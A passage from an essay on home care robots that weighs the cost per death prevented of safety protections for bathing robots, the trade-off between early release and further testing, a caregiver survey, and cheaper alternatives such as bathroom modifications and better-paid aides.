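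In the 100,000-robot fleet, the protection costs $4,750 per robot for the extra hardware, the rechecking and a share of the $50 million. That is about $1.2 million for each death prevented. In the 1,000-robot fleet, it costs $79,000 per robot, or $19.5 million for each death prevented. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. By that standard, the protection is worth its cost in the large fleet but not in the small one.

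A backup may still be worth having for a small fleet, because the calculation covers only one fault and much of the $50 million would also help prevent scalds, falls and other accidents. A maker that can't afford to protect 1,000 people in deep water can also choose not to have its robots put them in it.

The order in which a maker adds protections also affects the cost of each death prevented. A high-backed seat might cost $300 and, in the same fault tree, reduces drownings tenfold by itself, which works out to about $74,000 per death prevented. Once the seat is in place, the backup has fewer deaths left to prevent, so the backup's cost per death prevented rises tenfold, to about $12 million in the large fleet. Makers should therefore buy the cheap mechanical protections first, even though a second computer looks more impressive in an advertisement.

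### Would waiting cost more lives?

The shortage of caregivers is a strong argument for introducing care robots sooner. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects jobs for home health and personal care aides to grow by 17% between 2024 and 2034, with about 766,000 openings a year, many of them because workers leave. Japan's health ministry estimates that the country will need 2.72 million care workers in fiscal year 2040, about 570,000 more than it had in 2022.

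An often-repeated projection is that the United States will be short 355,000 paid caregivers by 2040. *Taking Care With Caregiving Robots* (Technology and Society, 2022) gives that figure and a much larger one, a shortage of 11 million relatives and friends who provide unpaid care. The shortage of unpaid helpers matters more to the argument, because a woman with no daughter nearby may have nobody to help her.

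People are harmed when they lack help at home, and no robot company has to answer for that harm. A man who can't wait for an aide may fall on his way to the toilet, and an exhausted wife may drop her husband or give him the wrong tablets. If a robot could prevent some of these accidents, each extra year of testing would leave people exposed to them.

Whether delaying release to test the robots would save lives depends on how many deaths they would prevent and how many they would cause, and nobody knows either rate yet. Suppose they would prevent one death a year for every 1,000 users. With 100,000 users, releasing them two years earlier would prevent 200 deaths. But if the untested robots also killed two in every 1,000 users each year, they would cause 400 deaths in that time. If they killed one in 10,000 each year, they would cause 20, and delay would lead to 180 more deaths than immediate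 release.

The argument for speed is much stronger for a robot that notices falls or brings water to someone in bed than for one that helps people into deep baths. The first kind may save lives and has few ways to kill. People who can't get into a tub without help aren't at risk of drowning in it while they wait for a robot.

Opponents of a quick release worry that early deaths would discredit the whole technology. The robotaxi company Cruise is a warning. In October 2023, another driver's car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six meters while trying to pull over. Pulling over is normally a safe response to a crash, but here it made her injuries worse. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because regulators said the company had withheld information about the accident,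 and the business never recovered.

The accident ruined one company, in large part because of how that company handled the facts, but it didn't end robotaxis in general. Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand. A care robot maker that reported a death promptly and fixed the cause might also survive, though families might be less forgiving than taxi passengers because a care robot is harder to replace than a taxi.

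According to Fast Company, Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics argues that companies should perfect the safety of humanoids in strictly regulated workplaces before bringing them into homes. Agility sells robots to workplaces, so starting there suits its business. The advice is still good for falls and collisions, but a robot would learn very little about wet skin or fainting from years in a warehouse.

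The other objection to speed is that frail users can't judge the risk. Technology and Society argues that companies have no right to experiment on children while they perfect caregiving robots, and that they will present their best results and hide the worrying ones. The same concern applies to a man with dementia, who may agree to a bath without understanding that a robot will give it. Even a clear-headed former engineer couldn't tell from a year of good baths whether the robot's death rate was one in a million or one in 100,000.

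But many people who need physical help can make their own decisions, and treating them as helpless would be insulting. A woman who can't move her legs may reasonably accept some danger to avoid having a stranger undress her. She should be free to do so once the robot has met a minimum standard and she has seen an honest estimate of the risk. The standard should be stricter for people who can't understand that estimate, because the relative who decides for them also gains free time when the robot provides the care.

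### What caregivers expect

Professional caregivers see both sides of this dispute. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 298 people who said they worked in healthcare or were connected with it, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Each watched videos of four kinds of robot, which delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, measured vital signs such as heart rate, or helped people walk. They then rated the robots and answered open questions about the risks.

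The participants liked all four robots. On a scale of 1 to 7, the American group gave the walking aid an overall rating of 6.07 and the bed-transfer robot 5.46, the lowest of the four. Participants also expected the bed-transfer robot to be less useful in their work than the robots that delivered supplies or measured vital signs. The differences were small, but they fit the written comments, in which people worried that the robot might malfunction and hurt or drop someone.

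Londoño and colleagues conclude that the participants saw robots as shifting risk rather than eliminating it. For example, a transfer robot may protect a nurse's back but expose the patient to a mechanical failure. One participant also pointed out that a caregiver has to watch the slow robot during the whole transfer, and could lose time on a ward with many patients. If two nurses can move a patient in five minutes and one nurse with a robot needs ten, the robot saves no working time. It may still prevent an injury, which can be a good enough reason to buy it.

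The survey measures opinions about short videos, so it can't show how much risk the robots shift. The participants were also thinking about hospitals, where a colleague can quickly come to help. At home, a robot could lower a paid caregiver's risk of back injury while raising the risk to a patient who is alone with the machine. The savings would then go to an agency or an insurer, not to the patient.

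Survey participants in Mexico and Chile rated the robots highly but were less likely than the Americans to say they would use them. Many mentioned high prices and unequal access. Expensive safety work could leave poorer families with no robot, or with a cheap one that nobody has tested properly.

### Cheaper ways to help

The cheapest alternative is often a better bathroom. Grab rails, a mixing valve, a supportive seat and a drain that opens by itself might cost a few thousand dollars in total. Using a motorized bath seat or washing with a cloth also avoids the need for a robot arm to hold someone up. None of these replaces a helper for someone who can't wash herself, but they make every kind of help safer, including a robot's.

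Paying a person to help with baths may cost less than using a bathing robot. If an agency charges $35 for an hour's visit, help with 180 baths a year would cost $6,300, about $300 more than renting a NEO, which can't get wet. Over five years, the visits would cost $31,500, compared with $34,250 for the bathing robot in the 100,000-robot fleet. The $50 million that the maker spends before selling its first robot would pay for a year of baths for nearly 8,000 people.

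The shortage of aides limits how much care money can buy, but Technology and Society argues that the shortage is partly artificial, since better pay would attract more people to the work. The typical American aide earned less than $17 an hour in 2024. Raising that to $25 would make each bath more expensive and would probably still leave some rural areas without enough aides, but it would start to help within months and needs no new technology.

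Robots can also do the chores while people give the physical care. *Designing for Caregiving* (Stegner and Mutlu, 2022), a study of seven caregivers at a senior living community in the American Midwest, describes a future in which a caregiver gives a robot routine tasks and spends the time with residents instead. This is the most promising use of the household robots now on preorder. If an aide spends half of a two-hour visit on laundry and dishes, a robot that did both would free an hour for an unhurried bath. Because the robot could fold laundry all night, it wouldn't matter much if each shirt took ten minutes.

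An agency or insurer that sees clean dishes may also cut the visit to one hour, and the person being bathed would then get no more attention than before. Whoever pays for the robot should agree in advance that the time the robot saves goes to care.

A robot for physical assistance makes the most financial sense when people need help at unpredictable times. Someone who needs help getting to the toilet at three in the morning can't wait for an aide to arrive at ten. Paying an aide $35 an hour for eight hours every night costs about $102,000 a year, nearly as much as the bathing robot from the 1,000-robot fleet costs over five years. A robot that could safely help someone to the toilet and back might therefore be worth buying even if making it safe were very expensive. A bath can be scheduled for an aide's visit, so it is one of the easiest jobs to leave to a person.
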